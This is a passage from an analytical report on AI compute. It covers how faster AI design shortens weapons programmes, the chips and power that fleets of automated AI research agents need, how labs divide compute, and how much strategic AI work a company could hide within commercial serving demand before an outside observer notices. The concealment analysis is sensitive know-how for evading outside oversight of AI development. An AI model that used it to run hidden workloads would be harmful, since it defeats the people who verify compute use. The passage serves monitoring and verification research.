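Many of the slow steps in a weapons programme come after the design, such as obtaining the materials, testing the parts and building the weapon in quantity, often in plants where safety rules limit the pace. Williams writes that the development of nuclear warheads is "measured in years" and expects no quick fix. He adds that simply asking an AI model for a nuclear weapon will not produce anything useful. The established nuclear powers also have decades of classified test results, which a newcomer cannot replace by buying chips.

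The effect of faster design on the whole programme depends on how much of the time design takes. If it takes a share s and AI makes it k times faster, then

new duration = old duration × (1 − s + s ÷ k)

With s at 20%, even instant design would shorten a ten-year programme by only two years. The later steps are also easier to detect. They need factories, test sites and specialised materials, and one of the Genesis challenges is to find signs of illicit nuclear activity in satellite images and other data. The United States announces some of its progress. In September, NNSA (2026) named the plant that had finished a set of components for a new bomb seven months early. A more secretive state would still need such a plant, although it would not announce it.

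The formula assumes that design affects nothing else, which supporters of AI in weapons work dispute. A better design may need fewer tests, use easier materials or be simpler to manufacture. The table uses invented durations to show what that could mean for an imaginary programme whose stages follow one another.

| Stage | Without AI (years) | Design ten times faster | Testing and production also halved |
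|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Obtaining materials | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Testing | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Production | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Total | 10 | 8.2 | 5.7 |

In this example, the indirect savings are worth more than the direct one. The main public evidence that they are achievable is Aires Tide, a test vehicle that measures the conditions a weapon would meet in flight. The laboratories designed it with AI on Venado and El Capitan, 3D-printed it, and dropped it twice over Utah in May 2026. NNSA (2026) says developing it was 15 times cheaper and seven times faster than with traditional manufacturing. 3Dnatives (2026) reports that it took five months instead of about two years, or closer to five times faster. NNSA may be using a different baseline.

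Aires Tide is good evidence that a well-equipped organisation can go from an idea to a flight test in months. It is weaker evidence about AI, because the laboratories changed their design and manufacturing methods at the same time. Sandia's project leader credited both in an interview with SIGNAL Media. Aires Tide was also a prototype, not a warhead that has to work reliably for decades, and its makers already had the printers, test range and supercomputers. Outsiders cannot fill in the table for a real warhead, since much of the detail is classified and NNSA has an interest in presenting its new methods as fast. A modest saving in testing and production seems plausible, but Aires Tide gives little reason to expect a large saving in obtaining nuclear materials.

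If the later stages get shorter, foreign governments will still have factories and test sites to watch, but less time to react. They may have much less to watch in biology, where a dangerous project need not have anything as distinctive as a nuclear plant. Bahrad Sokhansanj of the Institute for Law and AI, who used to work at Livermore, told Scientific American that faster civilian science could itself produce roadmaps to biological weapons. He suggested that Genesis pay for countermeasures and better security.

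## Automated AI research

In automated AI research, AI agents propose ways to improve a model, write the code, run the tests and interpret the results. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Automated research is likely to become a large use of inference, because a lab can always look for another improvement.

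Automated AI research needs chips for three purposes. The first is inference for the agents to read, think and write. The second is running experiments, because the usual way to test an idea is to train one model with it and another without it. The third is training the next model using the ideas that worked, which also involves inference to generate rollouts.

An experiment can need far more computing than the agent that designed it. Suppose an agent writes 50,000 tokens of code and notes to test a new way of ordering training data, and the test occupies 64 GPUs for a day. A rack running a model that takes ten times as much computing as Kimi K2.6 could write those tokens in four seconds, assuming 25,000-token prompts. The test would occupy the same rack for 21 hours. In mathematics, the agent can need far more computing than the test of its work. A server without AI chips checked the finished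 proof of the Riemann hypothesis in minutes.

### Racks for 10,000 to a million agents

In OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run, each agent wrote about 41 tokens a second on average. The table applies that rate to three fleet sizes, assuming a model about as demanding as Kimi K2.6 and Epoch's three prompt lengths.

| Agents | Output tokens per second | 8,000-token prompts | 25,000-token prompts | 128,000-token prompts |
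|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 410,000 | 1 rack (0.1 MW) | 3 racks (0.4 MW) | 39 racks (5 MW) |
| 300,000 | 12.3 million | 30 racks (4 MW) | 98 racks (13 MW) | 1,200 racks (160 MW) |
| 1 million | 41 million | 98 racks (13 MW) | 330 racks (44 MW) | 3,900 racks (530 MW) |

A frontier lab would probably use a more demanding model. If that model needs ten times as much computing per token, every figure for racks and megawatts is ten times as high, and 300,000 agents need between 300 and 12,000 racks. Research agents have long prompts, but if the cache is well managed, the middle column is the best guide. It gives 980 racks and about 133 megawatts for 300,000 agents.

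Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the capacity of OpenAI's data centres at 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. The 300,000 agents would have taken up 7% of that, and a million agents 23%. A company of OpenAI's size could therefore use its existing chips to run far more research agents than it has human researchers, as long as the agents only think and write.

### More copies or faster copies

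An operator can run many slow agents or a few fast ones on the same chips. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) is a supplement to AI 2027, a scenario in which AI overtakes human researchers by the end of 2027. It illustrates this tradeoff with 1,000 hypothetical inference chips from that year. Each chip has 17.8 terabytes of memory and can read 720 terabytes a second. The model has 10 trillion parameters, which occupy 5 terabytes.

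To run as many agents as possible, the operator puts the whole model on every chip. That leaves about 11 terabytes for KV caches, enough for 440 agents with 20,000 tokens of context each. At every step the chip reads 16 terabytes (the parameters and all the caches), so each agent gets

720 ÷ 16 = 45 tokens per second

The 1,000 chips run 440,000 agents, which together write about 20 million tokens a second.

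To make each agent as fast as possible, the operator spreads each copy of the model over ten chips and lets only ten agents share it. The ten chips read about 5.3 terabytes per step at a combined 7,200 terabytes a second, so each agent writes about 1,350 tokens a second. This setup supports only 1,000 agents, which together write 1.35 million tokens a second. It makes each agent 30 times faster but cuts total output by 93%.

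Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much the agents duplicate one another's work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), an economic model of AI research, has a parameter λ for this, which economists call "stepping on toes". If λ is below 1, doubling the research effort less than doubles the rate of progress. Suppose that λ applies to the number of agents but not to their speed. Then

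rate of progress ∝ speed × copies^λ

A fleet of 440,000 slow agents has 440 times as many agents as a fleet of 1,000 fast ones, but each fast agent is 30 times as fast. The two fleets make equal progress when 440^λ = 30, or λ ≈ 0.56. At lower λ, the smaller fleet makes more progress.

That comparison leaves out the time experiments take. An agent that thinks for an hour and then waits a day for a result takes 25 hours per cycle. Making the agent 30 times faster cuts the cycle to just over 24 hours, a saving of 4%. Fast agents are most useful for work with quick feedback, such as fixing bugs, and slow ones are good enough when experiments are long.

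Dean expects companies to choose something in between, running 300,000 copies at 230 tokens a second in early 2027 and 600,000 at 430 tokens a second by the end of the year. The early fleet would write 69 million tokens a second, the same output as 1.7 million agents working at the Navier–Stokes pace. Estimating the compute footprint of a fleet therefore requires the speed of its agents as well as their number.

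The maximum number of copies could be much higher than in Dean's example. Dean's model stores about 1.25 megabytes per token of context, while Kimi K2.6 stores about 0.036 megabytes, according to Epoch's figures. With a cache that small, the memory could hold many more agents, even though a larger model would probably need more per token than Kimi and research agents often have contexts longer than 20,000 tokens.

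### Rollouts as inference

Training used to involve little inference, because the developer fed the model a fixed collection of text. Reinforcement learning involves more, because each update changes the model slightly and the model must then generate fresh rollouts.

*Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) reports that generating rollouts took 49% of the average training step on an ordinary workload and 58% on one with longer reasoning. *SortedRL* (2026) puts rollout generation at up to 70% of computing resources when outputs can reach 16,000 tokens. In one stage of training for *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), a small reasoning model for Cantonese, the share was 81% for the 8-billion-parameter version and 87% for the 30-billion-parameter version. The larger version's rollouts averaged only about 3,700 tokens, but a few reached the limit of 16,384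 and delayed the rest.

These were small projects, and a frontier lab can generate rollouts and update the model on separate chips so that neither step delays the other. But frontier labs also train models on long agentic tasks, which need longer rollouts. Inference therefore probably takes at least half of the chip time in a lab's reinforcement learning. Failed runs add to the total. The reinforcement stage for both versions of the Cantonese model took 1,697 GPU-hours, or 2,472 including failed attempts, while all the other training took 327 GPU-hours.

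Rollouts run on the same software as a public chatbot and are also limited by memory bandwidth. In an agentic task, a rollout is an agent doing a practice job. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), which proposes that companies publish how they use their chips, therefore counts rollouts as internal inference, along with coding agents and model testing. Under that definition, much of what companies usually call training compute is inference.

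Labs also use inference to generate training data. Dean guesses that OpenAI used about a fifth of its 2024 compute for this, and that one of its models generated around 16 tokens for every one good enough to keep.

### How labs divide their compute between research and customers

The best historical breakdown is for OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that the company spent $5 billion on computing for research and development ($3 billion for training and about $2 billion for research) and $1.8 billion on inference for customers. The underlying documents dated from September 2024 and included projections for the rest of the year. The inference figure probably excludes what Microsoft spent on running OpenAI's models in its own products.

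| Company and period | Computing for R&D | Computing for customers | Customers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 26% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 40% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | most of $8.9 billion | less than $3 billion | under a third |

The 2025 figures for Anthropic are Epoch AI's reading of reports about the company's projections. The 2026 figures come from its IPO filing, as reported in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). The two sources' categories may not match exactly, but in all three periods Anthropic spent more on computing for its own research than for its customers, even though its revenue was growing extremely fast.

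Only a small part of the R&D computing seems to go into the final training runs of released models. GPT-4.5 was probably the most expensive model OpenAI released in the period Epoch studied. Epoch estimates that its final run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Even at the top of all three ranges, the run would have cost $1.2 billion, less than a quarter of the R&D total.

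The gap seems to be even wider at Anthropic. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports a statement by Sam McCandlish, the company's chief architect, that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer. Epoch puts Anthropic's computing at the end of 2025 at a million or more H100-equivalents. If a million H100s run at 40% of their rated speed, as Dean assumes for training, they perform 4 × 10²⁰ operations a second, and

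10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10²⁰) = 250,000 seconds ≈ 2.9 days

Spread over 90 days, such a run would need about 180 GB300 racks and 24 megawatts, less than a fifth of the power estimated earlier for 300,000 agents. Generating rollouts uses chips less efficiently than other training, but even at the 10% efficiency Dean assumes for serving customers, the run would take only 12 days on the million H100s. The rest of Anthropic's R&D computing must go to experiments, data generation, failed runs, agents and models it hasn't released.

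Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms have accounted for most of the recent growth in capabilities, but also calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both can be true if a lab uses most of its chips to find better algorithms and only a few to train a model with them. In that case, an outsider can infer little about the size of a lab's research effort from the size of its largest training run.

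### The AI 2027 forecast compared with 2026

In April 2025, Dean estimated how a leading AI company would divide its compute up to the end of 2027. Dean called the breakdown a best guess rather than an informed forecast, and it depends on the rapid progress assumed in the AI 2027 scenario.

| Use | 2024 | 2026 | Early 2027 | Late 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 30% | 20% |
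| Generating training data | 20% | 20% | 27% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 6% | 14% | 35% |
| Running research agents | 1% | 4% | 6% | 6% |
| Serving customers | 33% | 28% | 20% | 13% |
| Monitoring | 2% | 2% | 3% | 4% |

By late 2027, the company in the forecast has 15 million H100-equivalents and draws about 10 gigawatts. Its 600,000 agents would use about 600 megawatts, and their experiments would use 3.5 gigawatts. Dean keeps the agents at 6% of the total because more agents would only add to a surplus of research labour, while experiments would be in short supply.

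The 6% covers only a small part of the inference. Running agents, generating data, serving customers and monitoring together use 45% of the company's compute in late 2027. Post-training, which includes reinforcement learning, uses another 19%. If rollouts account for 49% to 87% of post-training compute, as in the small projects, inference uses 54% to 62% of the company's total compute, excluding any inference in the experiments.

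Dean's forecasts of total computing power have been close to Epoch's estimates. Dean expected the world to have the equivalent of 18 million H100s by the end of 2025, and Epoch estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million. Dean also forecast that the leading company would average 4 million over 2026. OpenAI started the year with about 1.7 million, and Epoch expected that number to grow about fourfold, which would give an average close to Dean's forecast.

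Compute spending has risen faster than Dean expected. Dean's tables give $30 billion or $40 billion for the leading company in 2026, but OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that OpenAI would spend $50 billion. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter. Dean's 28% share for customers also looks reasonable, given that Anthropic's is under a third.

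The forecast for the size of training runs was much too high, at least for Anthropic. Dean expected the leading company to finish a run of 4 × 10²⁷ operations by February 2026, at least 40 times as many as it took to train most of that year's Claude models. OpenAI has not published a comparable figure. The scenario may also predict capabilities too early, since it expects a superhuman AI researcher in the third quarter of 2027, while OpenAI's less ambitious goal is for March 2028.

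#### What the labs' own agents use

A rough check on the 4% for running research agents in 2026 is possible from what OpenAI's researchers spend. Gear Live (2026) reports that in mid-August the median researcher who used coding agents went through more than $600 of tokens a day, and the 90th percentile more than $7,000. If spending follows a log-normal distribution, which is common for amounts as uneven as these, then

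σ = ln(7,000 ÷ 600) ÷ 1.28 ≈ 1.92

average = 600 × e^(σ² ÷ 2) ≈ $3,800 a day

Every 1,000 such researchers would then use $3.8 million of tokens a day, or $1.4 billion a year. That is just under 3% of the $50 billion OpenAI planned to spend on computing in 2026, which seems close to the forecast.

But a bill at customer prices overstates the hardware needed. At $60 per million output tokens, $3.8 million a day buys about 63 billion tokens, or 730,000 a second. Generating them with a model ten times as demanding as Kimi K2.6 takes 58 racks and 8 megawatts, or 0.4% of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025. Unless OpenAI has many thousands of researchers, its agents were probably using a much smaller share of its chips in August than Dean forecast for the year. Usage was rising quickly, however. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by November the heaviest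 users were running up bills of as much as $23,000 a day.

OpenAI also measures its agents' work in time, and says it used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August (Fortune, 2026). Three agents writing 41 tokens a second for eight hours would use about $220 of tokens, far less than the estimated average of $3,800. Either OpenAI counts several copies of a model as one agent, or its research agents use many more tokens than those in the Navier–Stokes run. In the second case, the fleets in the first table would need correspondingly more racks.

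Anthropic publishes a different measure, the share of its research that AI leads rather than assists. Campbell (2026) reports the September figure in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. The share doesn't measure how many chips the research uses, because AI may need few tokens to lead a project whose experiments use a whole data centre.

### The dispute over experiments

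Even if agents can do most of a lab's research work, a lack of additional chips for experiments could limit how much faster the lab makes progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists several inputs that could hold research back, including human labour, chips for experiments, chips for inference and chips for training. Having plenty of one input may not help much if another is scarce.

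Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (unrelated to the σ in the spending estimate). Let L be research labour, whether by people or agents, and C the computing for experiments, each measured relative to today. A standard formula is

progress = [0.55 × L^ρ + 0.45 × C^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

As σ approaches 0, progress comes to depend only on the scarcer input. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes L^0.55 × C^0.45, which Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has used to model AI research. When σ is above 1, labour can increasingly substitute for experiments. The table shows how much progress speeds up when a lab gets more labour but no more compute for experiments.

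| σ | Ten times the labour | A hundred times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 1 times as fast | 1 times as fast |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 13 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 35 |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first attempt to estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing, from data on frontier AI companies. In their baseline model, the two are strong substitutes, so agents could speed up research a great deal without more chips. In an alternative model, which accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, σ is close to 0. The data on wages and research computing are too limited to show which model is right.

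The alternative model rests on the idea that some discoveries only show up at a large scale. If a useful experiment has to be a fixed fraction of the size of the latest training run, then

number of experiments = research computing ÷ (fraction × size of the latest run)

If a lab's computing capacity and the size of its training runs both grow fourfold, it can do no more of these experiments than before.

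McCandlish's figure weakens that argument. An experiment a tenth the size of a 10²⁶-operation training run would take a million H100s about seven hours, so those chips could run more than 1,200 such experiments a year. If training runs had grown to 4 × 10²⁷ operations, as Dean forecast, the same chips could run only about 30 experiments a tenth that size each year. Labs can also learn from much smaller runs, because scaling laws let them predict a larger model's error from a series of small ones. But a small test may miss a problem that only appears in a large model, and reinforcement learning experiments can take a long time however many chips a lab has.

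People who expect labour to substitute for experiments also argue that better researchers waste less, because they pick more promising ideas, catch bugs before they ruin a run and stop failing experiments early. Agents could do the same if they had good judgement. They are already good at watching training runs, with a 79% success rate on such checks in the tests that Udinmwen describes. But they failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference software, and completed without help only 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours.

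Adding agents does not remove the work that only people can do. For this reason, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, which leaves experiments out of its analysis, separates gains in efficiency from gains in capability. More efficient agents do more work per chip, while more capable agents can also take over tasks that previously required people. If a ten-day project includes two days of decisions that agents can't make, a million agents cannot finish it in less than two days, but a more capable model might cut those two days to one.

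#### Who gets the credit at Anthropic

The clearest recent evidence on the dispute comes from Anthropic, where METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined how much AI had sped up research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it to avoid helping competitors. METR also says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

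METR attributed 80% of the past year's acceleration to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that this gives too much credit to the agents. Suppose AI multiplies research labour by K. More ideas then need testing, so a sensible company also multiplies its research computing by K. In Greenblatt's model,

K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K

Measured in logarithms, labour contributes 55% of the gain and computing 45%. On that basis, the agents account for 55% of METR's 80%, or 44% of the acceleration. Without the extra computing, quadrupling labour would speed up progress by a factor of only 2.1.

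Anthropic's spending fits that account. If nearly all the computing that did not serve customers went to R&D, Anthropic spent around $6 billion on R&D computing in the first half of 2026, almost three times the 2025 rate. A company that could replace experiments with agents would have less reason to buy so much. This evidence is indirect, though, because some of the money went to rollouts and training, and Anthropic would have wanted more chips even without better agents. Chips were also scarce enough that rental prices rose by about 30% in 2026, according to Epoch. If Anthropic could not expand its research computing as quickly as it wanted, more of the credit should go to the agents.

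The evidence suggests that agents and experiments are complements, but probably less strictly than in Whitfill and Wu's alternative model. Kaplan's account of algorithmic progress and McCandlish's figure both suggest that labs can make large advances with experiments much smaller than Dean expected, but neither shows that labs could do so with fewer chips overall.

### How experiments change the footprint

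With the demanding model and 25,000-token prompts, the 300,000 agents need 980 racks, or about a quarter of a GPU per agent. Experiments therefore account for most of the footprint once they use more than a quarter of a GPU per agent on average. The table adds the experiments' power to the agents' 133 megawatts.

| GPUs running experiments, per agent | Racks for experiments | Power for experiments | Agents' share of the total |
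|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 42 | 6 MW | 96% |
| 0.1 | 420 | 56 MW | 70% |
| 1 | 4,200 | 560 MW | 19% |
| 10 | 42,000 | 5.6 GW | 2% |

Dean's forecast implies about 1.3 GB300 GPUs per agent for experiments in early 2027 and 3.5 by the end of the year. At ten GPUs per agent, the experiments alone would use as much power as outside forecasters expected OpenAI to have in total at the end of 2026.

The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a research project that Anthropic published in April 2026. Nine agents worked in parallel on an open-ended AI safety problem, proposing ideas, running experiments and sharing their findings in a forum. They closed 97% of the performance gap that the task measured, while two human researchers closed 23% in a week. The agents worked for 800 hours in total and used roughly $18,000 of computing.

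That is $22.50 per agent-hour, which would rent 5.6 GB200 GPUs at the retail price of $4. The actual number must be lower if part of the bill was for the agents' tokens at customer prices. At the full 5.6 GPUs each, 300,000 such agents would occupy about 23,000 racks and draw 3.2 gigawatts. Research that looks cheap with nine agents could therefore take up most of a large lab's capacity at that scale.

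Sam Altman's plan to run automated researchers on hundreds of thousands of GPUs makes more sense if those GPUs also run experiments. If agents only read, think and write, and each uses a quarter of a GPU, 300,000 GPUs could run more than a million agents. If each agent also used one GPU for experiments, the same GPUs would support about 240,000.

Experts who disagree about σ would also divide a lab's chips differently. If agents did all the labour and Greenblatt's formula still held, the lab would make the most progress by giving 55% of its research chips to agents and 45% to experiments. In Dean's forecast for late 2027, agents get about 15%. With one gigawatt for research, the lab could run 1.2 million agents under the first split and 330,000 under the second.

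The disagreement matters most for a state with fewer chips than its rival. Suppose the rival runs 300,000 agents on 133 megawatts and their experiments on 3.5 gigawatts, and the smaller state has a tenth as much power for experiments. By Greenblatt's formula, the smaller state could keep up with 6.6 times as many agents:

6.6^0.55 × 0.1^0.45 ≈ 1

Its two million agents would need about 880 megawatts and its experiments 350 megawatts. The total is 1.2 gigawatts, compared with the rival's 3.6 gigawatts. If σ is close to 0, no number of extra agents would make up for the missing experiments.

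## How much can be hidden in commercial demand

Every AI company with customers has a large and constantly changing serving load. Agents working for a government, or for the company itself, can run on the same chips with the same software. An outsider's chance of noticing them depends on how much compute they use relative to that load and how well the outsider can estimate the load.

### The size of commercial demand

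In May 2026 Epoch AI cited Google's statement that it was processing 1.2 billion tokens a second across all its products. For all providers, Epoch cited an estimate from the newsletter Exponential View of 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, or about 5 billion a second. More recent figures cover only part of Google's traffic. Rijo (2026) reports in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* that the APIs through which other companies use Google's models handled nearly 32 billion tokens a minute in October, or about 530 million a second.

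Most of these tokens are input, so comparing only a fleet's output with the published totals makes the fleet look far too small. If each request has 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, as Epoch assumes for general use, Google generates about 130 million output tokens a second and the whole world about 560 million. At the pace of the Navier–Stokes run, 300,000 agents generate 12.3 million output tokens a second, about 0.25% of the world total of 5 billion tokens. But if they read 25,000 tokens for every 1,000 they generate, they process 320 million tokens a second, which is 6% of the world total and more than a quarter of Google's.

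Token totals are also a poor guide to the amount of AI hardware. If everybody used a model like Kimi K2.6 on well-run GB200 and GB300 racks, about 1,300 racks drawing 180 megawatts could handle the world's 5 billion tokens a second. A model ten times as demanding would need 13,300 racks and 1.8 gigawatts. OpenAI alone had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Much of the world's AI hardware must therefore be doing something other than efficiently answering requests. Some of it trains models, some ranks posts and advertisements, and some is old or half idle. Outsiders don't know the proportions, and a strategic workload could run on hardware in any of these categories.

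### A test for whether a use stays hidden

A use stays hidden if it is smaller than the slack plus the observer's error in estimating capacity and demand:

U < S + E

Here U is the power the use draws, S is the slack in the operator's installed capacity and E is the error. The error matters because the company may have more chips than the observer thinks, or its customers may need fewer. If the two mistakes are independent, they combine as

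E = √(E_capacity² + E_demand²)

OpenAI's capacity is easy to estimate because the company disclosed it. Even so, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives a 90% range of 1.44 to 2.29 gigawatts around a central estimate of 1.95. OpenAI rounded its figure and did not make clear whether it includes cooling. The company could plausibly have had 340 megawatts more than the central estimate.

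Other companies are harder to assess. For Anthropic, Epoch had to rely on a memo that OpenAI wrote for its investors, and the top of the range is 37% above the central estimate. For Google DeepMind, the top is 61% above, mainly because nobody outside Google knows how much of the company's hardware the lab gets. An observer working from satellite images has a further margin of error for each site.

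Errors in estimating demand are probably at least as large. About half of OpenAI's computing went to research in 2025, which leaves roughly 950 megawatts for customers. Nobody publishes an error range for that figure. An error of 25%, or 240 megawatts, seems a modest assumption because token counts give only a rough idea of how much hardware is in use.

### Where slack comes from

People use AI more during working hours than at night. Suppose demand follows a smooth daily curve and the quietest hour has half the load of the busiest. The average load is then 75% of the peak, so a company with just enough chips for the busiest hour has a quarter of them idle on average. For OpenAI's 950 megawatts, the slack would average about 240 megawatts, ranging from nothing at the peak to 475 megawatts at the quietest time. Weekends would increase the slack, while customers in other time zones would reduce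 it. These proportions are illustrative, because companies don't publish hourly loads.

Agents on a project that lasts months can pause during the busiest hours with little loss. The operator must either store their caches during the pause or recompute them afterward. Kimi K2.6 uses 0.036 megabytes of cache per token, so 300,000 agents with 25,000 tokens of context each would need about 270 terabytes, which would fit on a few dozen solid-state drives.

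Companies also keep spare capacity for breakdowns and sudden surges, and they acquire more because they have to order chips well in advance. Labs often buy capacity before they know how much their customers will want (Axios, *AI's compute wars*, 2026). Anthropic has contracts for about $800 billion of computing, according to Downing, but its customers can leave at any time (Kahn, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, 2026). If demand slowed, Anthropic would have to pay for chips that nobody was renting, and running its own agents would be an obvious use for them.

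Developers often add capacity in large blocks. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent the whole of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s. A developer that takes over so many chips at once may need months to build up enough customer demand to use them all.

An operator can also free chips by postponing jobs that can wait. Many companies offer batch processing, in which a customer accepts a delay of up to a day for a lower price. If a fifth of OpenAI's serving load were batch jobs, the company could postpone them and free 190 megawatts for a day, nearly three times the highest estimate for the Navier–Stokes run. The postponed jobs still have to run the following night or weekend, so postponement suits a burst of a day or two much better than a fleet that runs for months.

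An AI developer also has slack in the chips it uses for its own research. These chips are busy, but no customer needs them, so the company can switch them to a different task.

### The test applied

With 240 megawatts of idle serving capacity and the two errors above, the limit for OpenAI at the end of 2025 is

240 + √(340² + 240²) ≈ 660 megawatts

That is about a third of the company's capacity. If OpenAI also gave up all its own research, the limit would rise by 950 megawatts to about 1.6 gigawatts.

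The table compares the strategic uses with a large site, a company and the world. The large site is New Carlisle in Indiana, which Amazon built for Anthropic. Epoch AI puts it at about 1.1 gigawatts. The company is OpenAI, at 1.9 gigawatts. The world figure of 18 gigawatts assumes that working chips are equivalent to 16 million H100s and are about as efficient on average as OpenAI's. For research agents, the table assumes a model ten times as demanding as Kimi K2.6 and prompts of 25,000 tokens.

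| Use | Duration | Power | Share of one large site | Share of one company | Share of the world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching one large program for flaws | 3 to 150 hours | 0.1 MW | 0.01% | under 0.01% | under 0.001% |
| Running language models at Venado's full capacity, on modern racks | continuous | 0.2 MW | 0.02% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
| Weakening HAWK | 60 hours | up to 1.7 MW | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
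| Navier–Stokes run | 88 hours | 4 to 69 MW | 0.4 to 6% | 0.2 to 4% | 0.02 to 0.4% |
| Searching 1,000 programs | 1 month | 0.6 to 28 MW | 0.05 to 3% | 0.03 to 1.5% | under 0.2% |
| Searching 100,000 programs | 1 year | 5 to 230 MW | 0.5 to 21% | 0.3 to 12% | 0.03 to 1.3% |
| Searching 100,000 programs | 1 month | 55 MW to 2.8 GW | 5 to 250% | 3 to 150% | 0.3 to 16% |
| 300,000 research agents, no experiments | months | 133 MW | 12% | 7% | 0.7% |
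| 1 million research agents, no experiments | months | 440 MW | 40% | 23% | 2% |
| 300,000 agents, 1 GPU each for experiments | months | 690 MW | 63% | 36% | 4% |
| 300,000 agents, 10 GPUs each for experiments | months | 5.7 GW | 520% | 300% | 32% |

All the concentrated uses are far below the limit of 660 megawatts. A fleet of 300,000 research agents that only think and write is also far below it, and even a million would fit. If each of the 300,000 agents also has one GPU for experiments, the fleet slightly exceeds the limit, but by far less than the uncertainty in any of the inputs. If the company runs that fleet in place of its ordinary research, the limit is 1.6 gigawatts and the fleet fits easily. Only the fleet with ten GPUs per agent and the most compute-intensive version of the one-month software search are clearly too big.

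These shares assume GB200 or GB300 racks. The same agents would draw more than ten times as much power on 2023 hardware. A company with a mixed fleet would presumably run its agents on the newest chips and use the older ones for customers with simpler requests.

An observer who watches a single site can detect less than the table suggests. Operators can send requests to whichever data centre has room, so the serving load at New Carlisle can fall while Anthropic's total stays the same. A company could also spread 133 megawatts over ten sites at about 13 megawatts each. The uncertainty in the world total is larger than almost any use in the table, but it is much less helpful to anyone trying to hide. Epoch AI estimates that between 12 and 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025, depending on how long buyers take to install their chips. That gap is more than twice OpenAI's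 fleet, though no single operator could use all of it.

The amount a company can hide also grows with its total capacity. Outside forecasters expected OpenAI to have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026. If slack and error stayed at a third of capacity, OpenAI could then hide 1.7 to 2 gigawatts, well above the size of the fleet that was borderline a year earlier.

### What a shortage does to the slack

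Slack will not necessarily keep pace with capacity, however. Epoch found that both Google's token total and the world's had been growing about tenfold a year, while the number of tokens the world's chips could produce, for a fixed model and context length, was growing by a factor of 3.4. If both trends continue, the time until demand uses up all the capacity is

t = ln(capacity ÷ demand) ÷ ln(10 ÷ 3.4) years

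Customers will need all of the capacity in less than eight months if they use half of it today, or in about 15 months if they use a quarter. Epoch concludes that a shortage is near or has already begun, especially for agents with long contexts. During a shortage, hidden work can no longer run on idle serving capacity and has to take capacity from customers or from the company's own research.

The newer evidence is less clear. Google's API traffic rose from 7 billion to nearly 32 billion tokens a minute in a year, a factor of about 4.6, well short of ten. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the world's capacity for agentic work grew by the same factor over a similar period. If those two rates were typical, slack would stay about the same.

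But a company can count only the tokens it processed. When it runs out of chips, its traffic can grow no faster than its capacity, even if customers want more. Growth of 4.6 times could therefore reflect either slowing demand or a company that is already full. The 30% rise in GPU rental prices in 2026 points towards a shortage, as does Epoch's comparison for software engineers. If everyone who programs with AI every day used as many tokens as employees at Meta or Apple, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. With 128,000-token prompts, all the world's GB200 and GB300 racks could generate only 500 million a second.

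If OpenAI had no idle serving capacity, its limit in the test would fall from 660 to about 420 megawatts. A fleet of 300,000 agents without experiments would still be well within the observer's error, but the company would have to take the chips from something else.

### Serving fewer customers

Reallocation means moving installed chips from customers to the developer's or a government's own work. It requires no construction, new power connections or chip purchases, so someone who watches only buildings would not see it. The chips can probably start running agents quickly. Experiments may take longer to move, because training needs fast connections between many chips, which some serving clusters lack.

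At OpenAI's size at the end of 2025, 300,000 agents that ran no experiments would take 14% of the computing that served customers. A million such agents would take 46%, and 300,000 with one GPU each for experiments would take 73%. The company could not reallocate quite all of this computing, because cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft also run the labs' models for their own customers, and Epoch notes that the developer may have no control over that hardware.

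Turning paying customers away is the bluntest way to free chips. A developer can start with people who pay nothing, or put more requests into each batch, so that everyone gets slower answers from fewer racks. It can also move customers to a smaller model. If it moves a share x of its serving load to a model that needs one r-th of the computing, then

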